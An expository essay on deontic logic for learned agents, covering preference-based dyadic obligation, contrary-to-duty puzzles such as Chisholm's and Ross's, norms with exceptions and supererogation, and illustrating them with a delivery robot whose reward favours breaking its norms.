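# Deontic Logic for Learned Agents: Norms Defined by Rankings of Outcomes

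## What is a norm in deontic logic, and what is a learned agent?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Medieval Islamic and European philosophers noticed that these notions are related to one another much as necessity and possibility are. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the modern discipline to a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists have since adopted it because they want to state precisely what a program ought to do and check whether it does.

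Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use "norm" for any statement of obligation, permission or prohibition, and write it as a formula of a deontic logic. A learned agent is a program that has learned how to act by trying actions and receiving scores for them, rather than by being given step-by-step instructions. It learns to act in a way that scores well, but that behavior is not guaranteed to follow the norms.

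### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians usually take obligation as basic and define prohibition, permission and optionality in terms of it. They write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement that can be true or false. Then p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (F p means O not-p), and permitted when its negation is not obligatory (P p means not-O not-p). A statement is optional when neither it nor its negation is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme as far back as William of Ockham. In everyday English "ought" is weaker than "must", but deontic logicians use "ought" for obligation, as Nair (2021) notes with some regret in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*.

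Take a delivery robot that carries a parcel across a town. Its trip can turn out in four ways:

- (a) it keeps to the road and arrives on time;
- (b) it keeps to the road and arrives late;
- (c) it takes the pavement and warns pedestrians;
- (d) it takes the pavement and gives no warning.

Two norms apply to it. The robot ought to stay off the pavement, and if it is on the pavement, it ought to warn people. (The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that tells the agent what to do after it has violated another.)

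The simplest semantics for O, P and F divides outcomes, which logicians call possible worlds, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A statement is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable outcome, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. For the robot, the acceptable outcomes are (a) and (b). It is off the pavement in both, so staying off the pavement is obligatory. It is on time in (a) but not in (b), so being on time is optional.

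The semantics needs one condition, that at least one outcome is acceptable. If none were, every statement would hold trivially in all the acceptable outcomes, so everything would be obligatory, including contradictions. The condition also prevents obligations from conflicting. If p and not-p were both obligatory, both would be true in some acceptable outcome, which is impossible. The standard system therefore rules out conflicts by construction, but whether real norms ever conflict is a separate question.

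A more contentious consequence is that an obligation to do two things implies an obligation to do each, because if p-and-q holds in every acceptable outcome, so does p. Nair discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that challenges this. Someone is invited to a former partner's wedding. The best course is to go and behave well, and the worst is to go and behave badly. The guest is able to behave well but would in fact behave badly. Some philosophers say the guest ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course. Others disagree, since accepting would actually lead to the worst one.

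Many people want deontic logic to be neutral in such disputes and compatible with any serious ethical theory. The standard system doesn't meet this requirement, because some ethical theories reject the inference from "you ought to do both" to "you ought to do each". Nair drops the requirement and treats a logic of obligation as an abstract theory like any other, which moral arguments can count for or against. On either view, the logic only determines what follows from a list of acceptable outcomes, and someone has to supply that list from outside.

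The list is also rather crude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* point out, the standard semantics only sorts outcomes into the two classes. The robot's outcomes (c) and (d) are both unacceptable, so the semantics does not rank the one with the warning above the other. A betterness ranking, which orders outcomes from better to worse, can distinguish them. It can also define the acceptable class as the set of best outcomes.

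### Describing behaviour and prescribing it

Engineers who verify software already use linear temporal logic (LTL) to describe behaviour over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, a sequence of states that a system passes through. "Always p" is true of a run if p holds now and at every later step, and "eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step. So "always off the pavement" seems a reasonable way to express the robot's first norm.

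If the robot drives onto the pavement, the formula "always off the pavement" is false of that run, but it is still true that the robot ought to have stayed off. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, holds that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because an agent can violate them without any inconsistency. If the designer asserts "always not A" as the norm and A then happens, the two statements contradict each other. A follow-up rule of the form "if always not A, and A, then do B" can never apply, because its condition can never be true, so the robot's duty to warn people when it is on the pavement would never take effect.

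Governatori builds a longer case around a fictional privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information unread makes up for the violation. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. In his example, someone without a court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal information unread. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. Under his own translation of the act into LTL, the same conduct counts as compliant.

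Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was wrong to render "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They wrote three LTL formulas that classify every possible run as fully compliant, weakly compliant (the agent commits a violation but later makes up for it) or violating. The formulas classify the troublesome episode as violating, as the lawyers had.

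They are right that LTL can pick out the bad runs. But Governatori had already conceded this, and his objection was that people must first reason about the norms to find out which runs are bad. The word "violating" is also only a label attached to the three formulas, not part of them. In LTL, a formula that picks out crimes is the same sort of object as one that picks out rainy days.

There are two common ways to bring the label into the language. One adds a statement s that means "some norm has been violated" and defines O p as "necessarily, if not p, then s". The American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed this in the 1950s, together with the assumption that s is not inevitable, which serves the same purpose as requiring at least one acceptable outcome. The definition works well formally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it risks being circular as an explanation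 of obligation if s can only be explained by mentioning obligations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) uses a temporal version, in which an action is forbidden under a norm when it leads to a violation at every possible next step.

The other way puts an obligation operator in front of a temporal formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a city with a children's playground. The inner formula is true if, with probability at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground. The operator turns this condition into a norm, which is that the drone ought to see to it that the condition holds. If a careless drone makes the inner formula false, the full statement of the obligation is still true. Their logic defines the operator using a ranking of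 the drone's options.

### Agents that learn from reward

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward that the agent receives as it acts. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. The model includes probabilities because actions can fail. In the drone example, a chosen move succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction.

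The delivery robot's task is a very small MDP. The robot starts at the depot, where it chooses between road and pavement. On the pavement it chooses whether to warn people, and on the road whether to hurry. For now, we assume that it can bring about any of the four outcomes with certainty and that it receives its reward once, at the end of the trip.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. It could depend on everything that has happened so far, but according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rule based only on the present state is enough to maximise reward if the transitions and the reward depend only on the present state and action and do not change over time.

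*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the Q-value of an action in a state as the reward for taking that action now plus the expected sum of later rewards if the agent follows its policy from then on. Many authors multiply rewards by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. The Q-value depends on the policy. If outcome (c) gives a reward of 9 and outcome (d) gives a reward of 10, then turning onto the pavement has a Q-value of 9 for a robot whose policy is to warn people once there and 10 for a robot whose policy is to keep quiet. A reward-maximising policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Given the Q-values of such a policy, an agent can maximise its expected total reward by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

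A learned agent does not know them. In most cases, as Makarova and Abbas note, the agent does not even know the reward structure in advance and discovers it while trying to maximise it. So it works with estimates. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out the most familiar method, Q-learning, which corrects an estimate after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state − old Q(s, a))

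Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half and all the robot's estimates start at zero. The first silent trip along the pavement raises the estimate for silence to 5, the second to 7.5 and the third to 8.75, approaching the true value of 10. If the robot, trying actions at random, has made four pavement trips with a warning and only two without, its estimates are about 8.4 for warning and 7.5 for silence. If it then takes the action with the higher estimate, it warns people, but only because it happened to try warning more often. One more silent trip would raise the estimate for silence to 8.75, and the robot would choose silence instead.

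Larger agents don't store Q-values in a table. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn a function for estimating Q-values from methods that directly adjust the policy's parameters to increase reward. Developers train language models in the same framework. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. For agents that use tools over many turns, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole sequence of tokens as one action and gives the reward only at the end. Most of that reward is for verified completion of the task, with smaller weighted terms for things like following a style guide.

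In all these systems, a search through possible behaviours produces the policy, so a designer cannot check for a norm such as "stay off the pavement" by looking for a line of code. Alcaraz argues more generally that learning by trial and error copes well with complicated environments but gives no guarantee about what the system has learned, or which norm it would favour if two clashed.

The result of the search depends on what earns reward, which is usually doing the job. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give their drone 10 points at the hospital and take away 1 point everywhere else, so the shortest route earns the most points, even if it crosses a playground. We can assume that the delivery robot has the same kind of reward. The pavement is its quick route, and warning people slows it down a little.

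| Outcome | Reward | Norms violated | Standing by the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) road, on time | 8 | none | best, tied with (b) |
| (b) road, late | 5 | none | best, tied with (a) |
| (c) pavement, with warning | 9 | stay off the pavement | worse than (a) and (b) |
| (d) pavement, no warning | 10 | both | worst |

The norms rank (a) and (b) equally, both above (c), and (c) above (d). The reward reverses each of these preferences, so the reward-maximising policy leads to (d), the worst outcome under the norms. An agent can be trained for compliance as well as reward, but if the robot learns only from this reward, better training makes (d) more certain, while a partly trained robot might still warn people occasionally.

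## How does a ranking of outcomes yield obligations and prohibitions?

The delivery robot's two norms put its four outcomes in order. Dyadic deontic logic does the reverse, taking a ranking as given and defining norms from it. It is called "dyadic" because its obligation operator takes two statements, a condition and what is obligatory under that condition. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces the approach to Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969. Spohn reports that Hansson criticised earlier dyadic systems that consisted only of axioms. Hansson instead proposed three systems defined by their semantics.

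### The best outcomes that satisfy a condition

Call an outcome in which A is true an A-outcome. The definition is then:

O(B | A), "B is obligatory given A", is true when every best A-outcome is a B-outcome.

B is obligatory given A when B is true in all of the best outcomes among those in which A is true. B is permitted given A when it is true in at least one of these best outcomes, and forbidden when it is true in none. An unconditional obligation is an obligation under a condition that is always true, so no outcomes are excluded.

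"Best" has two definitions, which can differ when some outcomes are incomparable. An infinite set of outcomes may also have no best member. Neither problem arises for the robot, because it has only four outcomes and all of them are comparable.

| Condition | Outcomes left | Best set | Obligatory | Optional | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (a), (b), (c), (d) | (a), (b) | staying off the pavement | being on time | taking the pavement |
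| on the road | (a), (b) | (a), (b) | nothing new | being on time | nothing new |
| on the pavement | (c), (d) | (c) | warning people | nothing new | keeping silent |

In the last row the robot has already violated a norm, but the definition still distinguishes a better way to go on from a worse one. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, gives a human example, first published in 1974. You ought not to be robbed, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best possibilities, and in the best of those that remain, you are helped.

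Lewis observes that dividing outcomes into only ideal and less than ideal isn't enough for this. With only two classes, a designer might try to write the second norm as "it ought to be that, if the robot is on the pavement, it warns people". That is true only because the robot is never on the pavement in an ideal outcome. "It ought to be that, if the robot is on the pavement, it keeps silent" is true for the same reason.

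Under Lewis's own truth condition, B is obligatory given A when some outcome with both A and B ranks above every outcome with A but not B. With finitely many outcomes, all comparable, this agrees with the first definition except when A is impossible. In that case there are no best A-outcomes, so the first definition makes everything obligatory, as the standard semantics does when no outcome is acceptable, while Lewis's makes nothing obligatory. Lewis found no good reason to prefer either answer, and showed how to define each operator in terms of the other.

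Lewis deliberately left open where the ranking comes from. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, derive it from a list of criteria in order of priority, where any outcome that meets a stricter criterion also meets the laxer ones. One outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every criterion that the other meets. For the robot, the list could be "off the pavement", followed by "off the pavement, or on it with a warning". Outcomes (a) and (b) meet both criteria, (c) meets only the second and (d) meets neither, which gives the ranking in the table. If the robot also violates the second norm, all the remaining outcomes are equally bad because none of them meets either criterion.

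### Chisholm's puzzle

The standard test for a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations comes from a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The standard logic has only unconditional obligation and the ordinary "if" (true whenever its first part is false). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways of writing the sentences in this logic, and none keeps them both consistent and independent of one another.

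The first version puts "ought" in front of all of sentence 2 but inside sentence 3. Sentence 2 becomes "it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them", which together with sentence 1 implies that he ought to tell them. Sentence 3 becomes "if he doesn't go, then it ought to be that he doesn't tell them", which together with sentence 4 implies that he ought not to tell them. The standard logic excludes conflicting obligations, so the set is inconsistent.

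The other versions treat the two conditionals alike, and each makes one of the sentences redundant. If we put "ought" in front of both, sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, because he goes in every acceptable outcome, which makes "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" trivially true there. If we put "ought" inside both, sentence 2 follows from sentence 4, because he doesn't go, which makes any conditional starting with "if he goes" trivially true.

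With conditional obligation as a basic notion, a ranking of four outcomes is enough. Parent's survey gives this model:

| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| best | he goes and tells them |
| in between | he goes without telling them |
| in between | he neither goes nor tells them |
| worst | he tells them and doesn't go |

In the best outcome he goes, so sentence 1 is true. In the best outcome where he goes, he tells them, so sentence 2 is true. In the better of the two outcomes where he stays at home, he has not told them, so sentence 3 is true. Sentence 4 is about which outcome is actual, and it is true in two of the four. It doesn't matter how the two middle outcomes compare.

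The three obligations are also independent. If going unannounced were best, only sentence 2 would be false. If staying at home in silence were best, only sentence 1 would be false. If raising false hopes were better than staying at home in silence, only sentence 3 would be false.

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that the pattern in philosophers' examples also occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The paper uses the failed versions to teach students why newer deontic logics exist.

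### Two inferences that have to fail

According to Parent's survey, the model works only because two natural rules of inference are invalid in it. One is factual detachment, the step from "B is obligatory given A" and "A is true" to "B is obligatory". Suppose Jones doesn't go, and given that he doesn't go, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Factual detachment would then give him an unconditional obligation not to tell them. But he tells them in the best outcome overall, so his unconditional obligation is to tell them.

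The other is strengthening of the antecedent, the step from "B is obligatory given A" to "B is obligatory given A and C". Jones ought, unconditionally, to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Strengthening would add the condition that he doesn't go, and so oblige him to announce a visit he isn't going to make.

A related inference, called deontic detachment, does hold. It goes from "A is obligatory" and "B is obligatory given A" to "B is obligatory". If A is true in all the best outcomes, then each of them is also one of the best A-outcomes, so B is true in it. This is why Jones is obliged to tell his neighbours. A logic can't accept both kinds of detachment without restriction, since Jones would then be obliged both to tell them and not to tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers tended to divide into camps over which to keep.

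Van Benthem and colleagues accept the loss of strengthening as exactly what a definition in terms of the best outcomes should lead to. The best outcomes under a narrower condition may be different ones. If the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of outcomes, strengthening A to "A and C" is still safe whenever C is permitted given A. Some of the best A-outcomes are then C-outcomes, and these are exactly the best outcomes with both A and C. This restricted rule doesn't apply to Jones, because he is not permitted to stay at home.

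### From a conditional norm to an actual duty

The loss of factual detachment is harder to accept. People state conditional norms so that someone in the relevant situation will know what to do. If "given that you are on the pavement, you ought to warn people" never lets us conclude "you ought to warn people", the norm has no clear use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the central challenge for those who reject factual detachment.

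But unrestricted factual detachment has unpleasant results too. In a 1984 example by James Forrester, the law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but also requires that if Smith does murder Jones, he do it gently. Suppose Smith is going to murder Jones, though he could refrain. By factual detachment, he then has a duty to murder Jones gently. It seems wrong that he could acquire a duty to do something terrible merely because he is going to do something terrible that he could avoid.

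A common compromise allows detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. If A is true in every outcome that is still possible, then the best A-outcomes are the best outcomes, and B is obligatory unconditionally. Suppose the robot is on the pavement and can't turn back. Only outcomes (c) and (d) remain possible, so the robot ought to warn people. At the depot it has no such duty, even if its policy is certain to take it onto the pavement, because it can still take the road. I think this is the right answer for both the robot and Smith, although much remains to be decided about what counts as settled.

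Linguists also object that O(B | A) is a single indivisible operator, whereas "If you don't go, you ought not to tell them" appears to combine an ordinary "if" with an ordinary "ought", so its meaning should come from theirs. In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account, an if-clause narrows the possibilities that "ought" applies to. "You ought to go" is about the best outcomes compatible with the circumstances, and "if you don't go" removes the ones in which you go before "ought" picks out the best. This explains how the sentence is put together, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inferences it licenses differ little from those of the dyadic logics. The semantics isn't settled, and *Deontic Modal Expressions* (Dowell 2025) surveys some fifteen years of work by linguists and philosophers re-examining Kratzer's account.

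Other logicians begin with explicit rules and make factual detachment the basic operation. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't review it. The logic lets a rule produce only obligations that are consistent with the facts. If she doesn't review the budget, the rule that she ought to review it produces no obligation, and the conflict between having to submit the budget and having not to submit it disappears.

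If an obligation disappears when someone violates it, the violation seems to disappear too. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, recalls that Prakken and Sergot raised this objection in 1996 to earlier logics that drop violated obligations. For example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the logic stops deriving "there ought to be no fence" once someone puts up a fence, nothing shows that the owner has broken a rule. A ranking avoids this problem because the outcomes without a fence are still the best ones, whatever the owner has done.

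### Ross's paradox

The Danish jurist and philosopher Alf Ross raised a different objection in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, you mail it in all the best outcomes. In those outcomes it is also true that you mail it or burn it, so you ought to mail it or burn it, and burning the letter would fulfil this second obligation.

The paradox depends on inheritance, the principle that the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory. Defining obligations by a ranking of outcomes doesn't avoid the paradox, because it preserves inheritance. If every best A-outcome is a B-outcome and B implies C, then every best A-outcome is a C-outcome. Von Wright, in *Deontic Logics*, accordingly found that the paradoxes of the one-place system reappear in the two-place one.

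The ranking does better with another well-known problem for inheritance, the Good Samaritan paradox. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this means it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him, inheritance implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. Lewis's example shows how to avoid this conclusion, since the help is obligatory given the robbery, but the best outcomes overall include neither the robbery nor the help.

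A smaller remaining oddity is that A is always obligatory given A, because every best A-outcome is an A-outcome. For example, given that the robot is on the pavement, it "ought" to be on the pavement. One possible remedy is to exclude "obligations" that nobody could violate under the given condition. The encyclopedia describes a similar remedy for the result that logical truths are obligatory.

Defenders of inheritance reply to Ross that the obligation to mail the letter remains. Someone who burns the letter makes "mail it or burn it" true but still violates the obligation to mail it. The derived obligation to mail or burn the letter also doesn't permit burning it, since nobody burns it in any of the best outcomes. Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971) attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion. Others attribute it to how people use language, because telling someone to mail or burn a letter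 is misleading when you could have told them to mail it.

These replies seem good enough to defend the logic, but they don't make derived obligations safe to use on their own. Because the robot ought to stay off the pavement, it follows that it ought to stay off the pavement or keep silent. The silent pavement trip in (d), the worst outcome, satisfies this derived obligation, so a monitor that tested only for that obligation would pass it.

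### Norms with exceptions

Strengthening the antecedent leads to absurd results when Jones stays at home, but people rely on it all the time. A child who hears "don't eat with your fingers" will rightly assume that this applies on Tuesdays and at other people's houses. The American philosopher John Horty has argued since the 1990s that logics based on rankings can't handle this properly. His example is from table manners:

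- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

Someone who knows only the first rule should conclude that it applies to asparagus too. After learning the other two, they should withdraw that conclusion, but should still conclude that the napkin belongs on the lap when there is asparagus. In the classical systems, adding a premise never requires anyone to withdraw a conclusion.

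Horty's second point is a more serious problem for the classical definition. The first rule implies that nobody eats with their fingers in the best outcomes overall. The third implies that everyone served asparagus eats it with their fingers in the best asparagus outcomes. If one of the best outcomes overall contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus outcomes, and the diner would have to both use their fingers and not use them. So none of the best outcomes overall contains asparagus, and the definition implies that you ought not to be served it. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. Likewise, if the robot may not use the pavement but must use it when the road is closed, the definition implies that the road ought to be open.

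Delgrande's 2020 method avoids the fallacy by not counting a norm as violated when a more specific norm overrides it and the agent complies with the specific one. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating other food with cutlery. But some of the best outcomes now involve eating with fingers, so "you ought not to eat with your fingers" is no longer true in general, which Parent describes as the general norm having drowned.

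Parent's system keeps Delgrande's ranking by ideality and adds a second ranking by normality. The designer supplies a list of norms and a list of statements about what is normally the case, here "normally, no asparagus is served". One outcome is at least as ideal as another if every norm violated in it is also violated in the other. An outcome is more normal the fewer statements of normality it makes false, with the more specific statements taking priority. Leaving out the napkin, the outcomes are:

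| Outcome | Norms violated | Normal? |
|---|---|---|
| other food, cutlery | none | yes |
| other food, fingers | no fingers | yes |
| asparagus, fingers | none | no |
| asparagus, cutlery | fingers for asparagus | no |

The truth condition also changes. B is obligatory given A when at least one of the most normal outcomes with A and B is not equalled or bettered by any of the most normal outcomes with A and not-B. "You ought not to eat with your fingers" holds because the most normal outcome with cutlery, in the first row, is better than the most normal outcome with fingers, in the second. "You ought not to be served asparagus" requires comparing the first two rows with the last two. Eating asparagus with fingers violates nothing and is as good as anything in the first two rows, so there is no such obligation. Given asparagus, only the last two rows matter, and eating with fingers is obligatory.

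Adding a norm to the list can also remove a conclusion. If the list contains only "no fingers", every outcome in which someone eats with their fingers violates it, so eating with fingers is prohibited even when asparagus is served. Adding the asparagus norm changes the ranking, and the prohibition no longer applies to asparagus. Parent proves that a listed norm "B given A" extends to "B given A and C" as long as no listed norm defeats it and A, B and C can all be true together. The napkin norm meets these conditions, so it still applies when asparagus is served.

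One norm defeats another only if their requirements conflict, the defeating norm has the more specific condition, and that condition can hold without violating the defeated norm. The last criterion keeps contrary-to-duty norms from counting as exceptions. For example, "if you murder, murder gently" does not defeat "do not murder", because it applies only to someone who is already violating that prohibition.

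The system handles Horty's examples, and Parent shows that its deontic part can be translated faithfully into an established rule-based logic. But Parent's guarantee against drowning holds only if the designer lists the condition of every exception as abnormal. If a town had so many roadworks that nobody would list "roads are normally open", the robot's general duty to stay off the pavement would drown again.

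### Explicit norms and an agent's beliefs

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (October 2026), Engesser and Ciabattoni use rules instead of a ranking, partly because they think ranking-based logics struggle with factual detachment. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) In their logic, the designer writes down conditional norms. Detachment is an axiom, so if a norm makes B obligatory given A, and A is true, then B is obligatory. Strengthening is not valid for these explicit norms. A norm can require or forbid only simple statements or other norms, not combinations built with "and" or "or". This blocks Ross's paradox, since nobody can write "mail it or burn it" as an obligation, but it also prevents a designer from requiring a robot to "warn people or stop".

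A norm's conditions can include what an agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle behind it and possibly a cyclist on its right. "Don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist" and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" are different norms, and only the second applies to a car that has no belief either way.

To choose an action, the agent gives each norm a weight and minimises the total weight of the norms it violates, assuming the worst about anything it doesn't know. Suppose the norm to make way for the emergency vehicle has weight 1 and the norm against moving right when there is a cyclist has weight 2. A car that is unsure about the cyclist stays put, because the violated weight is 1 if it stays and could be 2 if it moves. If there is no cyclist, moving would have violated neither norm, so the best choice given the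 car's beliefs differs from the best choice given the facts.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two coincide if the agent's beliefs are true, the norms' conditions refer only to those beliefs, and the agent knows which norms are in force and whether the fixed facts they concern hold. In the example, the first norm becomes "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and the second becomes "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". The norms can no longer conflict, and staying put violates neither.

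The weights also make Forrester's example less troubling. Detachment still gives a murderer a duty to be gentle, but an agent that minimises violations compares all its options, and not murdering anyone carries no penalty. If the delivery robot's penalty is 2 for taking the pavement and 1 for failing to warn people there, outcomes (a) and (b) have a total penalty of 0, (c) has 2 and (d) has 3. The dyadic logic started from this ranking, and any positive weights would produce it, because violating both norms always carries a larger penalty than violating only the first. With more norms, the weights do affect the order, and the designer has to pick weights that match the intended priorities.

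## What does a norm require when several outcomes tie for best?

Outcomes (a) and (b) tie for best, so the norms require only what the two have in common. The delivery robot has to stay off the pavement, but it doesn't have to be on time. Tied outcomes are ranked as equally good, whereas incomparable outcomes aren't ranked against each other at all.

Suppose the town opens a tram line, and a trip by tram violates neither norm and ties with (a) and (b). "Take the road" was obligatory before, because the road was the only way to stay off the pavement. A tram trip is now one of the best outcomes, so only "stay off the pavement" remains obligatory. In general, if the ranking is transitive, adding an outcome that ties with the best ones can remove obligations but can't create any. The new best set contains the old one, so anything true throughout the new set was already true throughout the old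 one.

Breaking a tie can add obligations but can't remove any. Suppose a designer ranks one outcome above another that it used to tie with, and changes nothing else. Any outcome that is at least as good as all its alternatives under the new ranking was also at least as good as all of them under the old one. The best set can therefore lose members but not gain any, so whatever was true in all the best outcomes still is.

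Ties further down the ranking affect only conditional obligations. If (c) and (d) tied, the robot would still have to stay off the pavement, but it would have no duty to warn anyone if it were already there.

### Small differences and going beyond duty

Suppose the robot's operator likes punctual deliveries and ranks (a) slightly above (b). The set of best outcomes then contains only (a), so being late is forbidden. The size of the margin makes no difference, so a delivery that is one second late is as forbidden as one that is an hour late. If earlier is better and a software update lets the robot arrive ten seconds sooner, the trip that was previously best becomes forbidden.

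Definitions that don't mention a best set can have the same problem, which comes from turning every strict preference into a duty. *Deontic modality based on preference* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2014) calls p obligatory when, of the situations most similar to the present one, the closest in which p is true has a higher utility than the closest in which p is false. If the robot is going to arrive late by road, the most similar punctual outcome is (a), which is slightly better than (b), so punctuality is again obligatory.

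Moral philosophers call this the problem of supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern secular debate to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". In Oshima's example from *On Supererogation*, Adam should visit his friend Bob, who has been ill. Cooking dinner for Bob as well would be morally better, but it is optional. These claims seem consistent, but if Adam is obliged to do whatever he does in all the best outcomes, he has to cook. In *Doing Well Enough*, McNamara objects more generally that the traditional framework can't distinguish what morality demands from what it recommends.

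Some philosophers accept the demanding conclusion. *Must We Be Perfect* (2021) argues, without relying on any particular moral theory, that the best possible action is always obligatory, so nobody can do more than duty requires. On that view the definition is correct. But most people's moral judgements leave room for going beyond duty, so a logic that excludes it builds in a disputed ethical claim.

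### Coarser rankings

The simplest repair is to ignore small differences. A designer could, for example, count arrival times as tied when they differ by no more than five minutes. Ties of this kind aren't transitive. If the robot can arrive on time, four minutes late or eight minutes late, the first two tie and so do the last two, but arriving on time is strictly better than arriving eight minutes late. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), which encodes these logics for proof software, traces such cases to work by Luce in 1956.

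The best outcomes here are arriving on time and arriving four minutes late, so the robot ought to be at most five minutes late. Being late is permitted, so if the ranking were transitive and complete, this obligation would still hold given that the robot is late. But in this ranking, four minutes and eight minutes tie for best among the late outcomes, so a late robot no longer has to arrive within five minutes.

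Fixed bands avoid this. If every arrival up to five minutes late belongs to one band and every later arrival belongs to a lower one, ties are transitive again. The boundary between bands is still sharp, but the designer chooses where it falls, and it doesn't move when the robot gets faster.

Either way, the ranking no longer records that arriving on time is better than arriving four minutes late. In Adam's case, treating the two visits as tied makes cooking optional, but it also makes it false that cooking would be better. A defender might answer that people switch between rankings, perhaps using a purely moral one when they say that cooking is better and one that includes Adam's own wishes when they say that it is optional. Oshima replies that if switching were so easy, people would be just as inclined to deny that cooking is better, and they aren't. This is a good objection to coarse rankings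 as an account of what "should" means. It matters less to a designer, who can keep two rankings and say which one defines the norms.

### A threshold of acceptability

Another option is to keep the detailed ranking and add a separate line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, as McNamara's system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* illustrates this with someone who has to contact a colleague on business and can email, phone or visit. All three are acceptable, but more personal contact is better.

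| Option | Permitted? | Beyond the call of duty? | Less than the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | yes | no, it is the minimum | yes |
| phone | yes | yes | yes |
| visit | yes | yes | no, it is the maximum |

The only obligation is to make contact in one of these ways. A permitted option is beyond the call of duty if it differs from the least that duty allows, and "permissibly suboptimal" if it differs from the best. Phoning is both, because it is neither the least nor the best of the permitted options. *Supererogation in deontic logic* (1997) gives complete sets of axioms for three versions of this semantics.

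Oshima builds a similar threshold into the meaning of "should". Roughly, Adam should visit Bob if, among the options under discussion, the only way to make the situation good enough includes visiting. Visiting without cooking is good enough, so he doesn't have to cook. Different words can have different thresholds. A student who needs to hand in one paper to pass the course and two to get a decent grade must hand in one and should hand in two.

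For the robot, a line drawn just below (b) gives the intended result. The road is obligatory, and being on time is better than being late but still optional.

Once the robot is on the pavement, a fixed threshold, like any division into two classes, cannot distinguish (c) from (d), because both fall below it. The threshold would have to drop when no acceptable outcome is left. Oshima lets it vary with context, but a designer would need a rule for how far it drops. If it always sits a fixed distance below the best remaining outcome, the problem with the five-minute tolerance returns.

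### Whatever is better than something permitted is permitted

Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, gives up the idea that obligations are whatever holds throughout some set of outcomes. (He is not the Bengt Hansson who introduced the dyadic systems.) One of his reasons is that this idea leads to inheritance, the principle that whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory. If you ought to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to save someone from drowning, inheritance implies that you ought to take the boat without consent, which is doubtful considered apart from the rescue. He proposes ranking actions as well as outcomes and deriving obligations from the ranking of actions.

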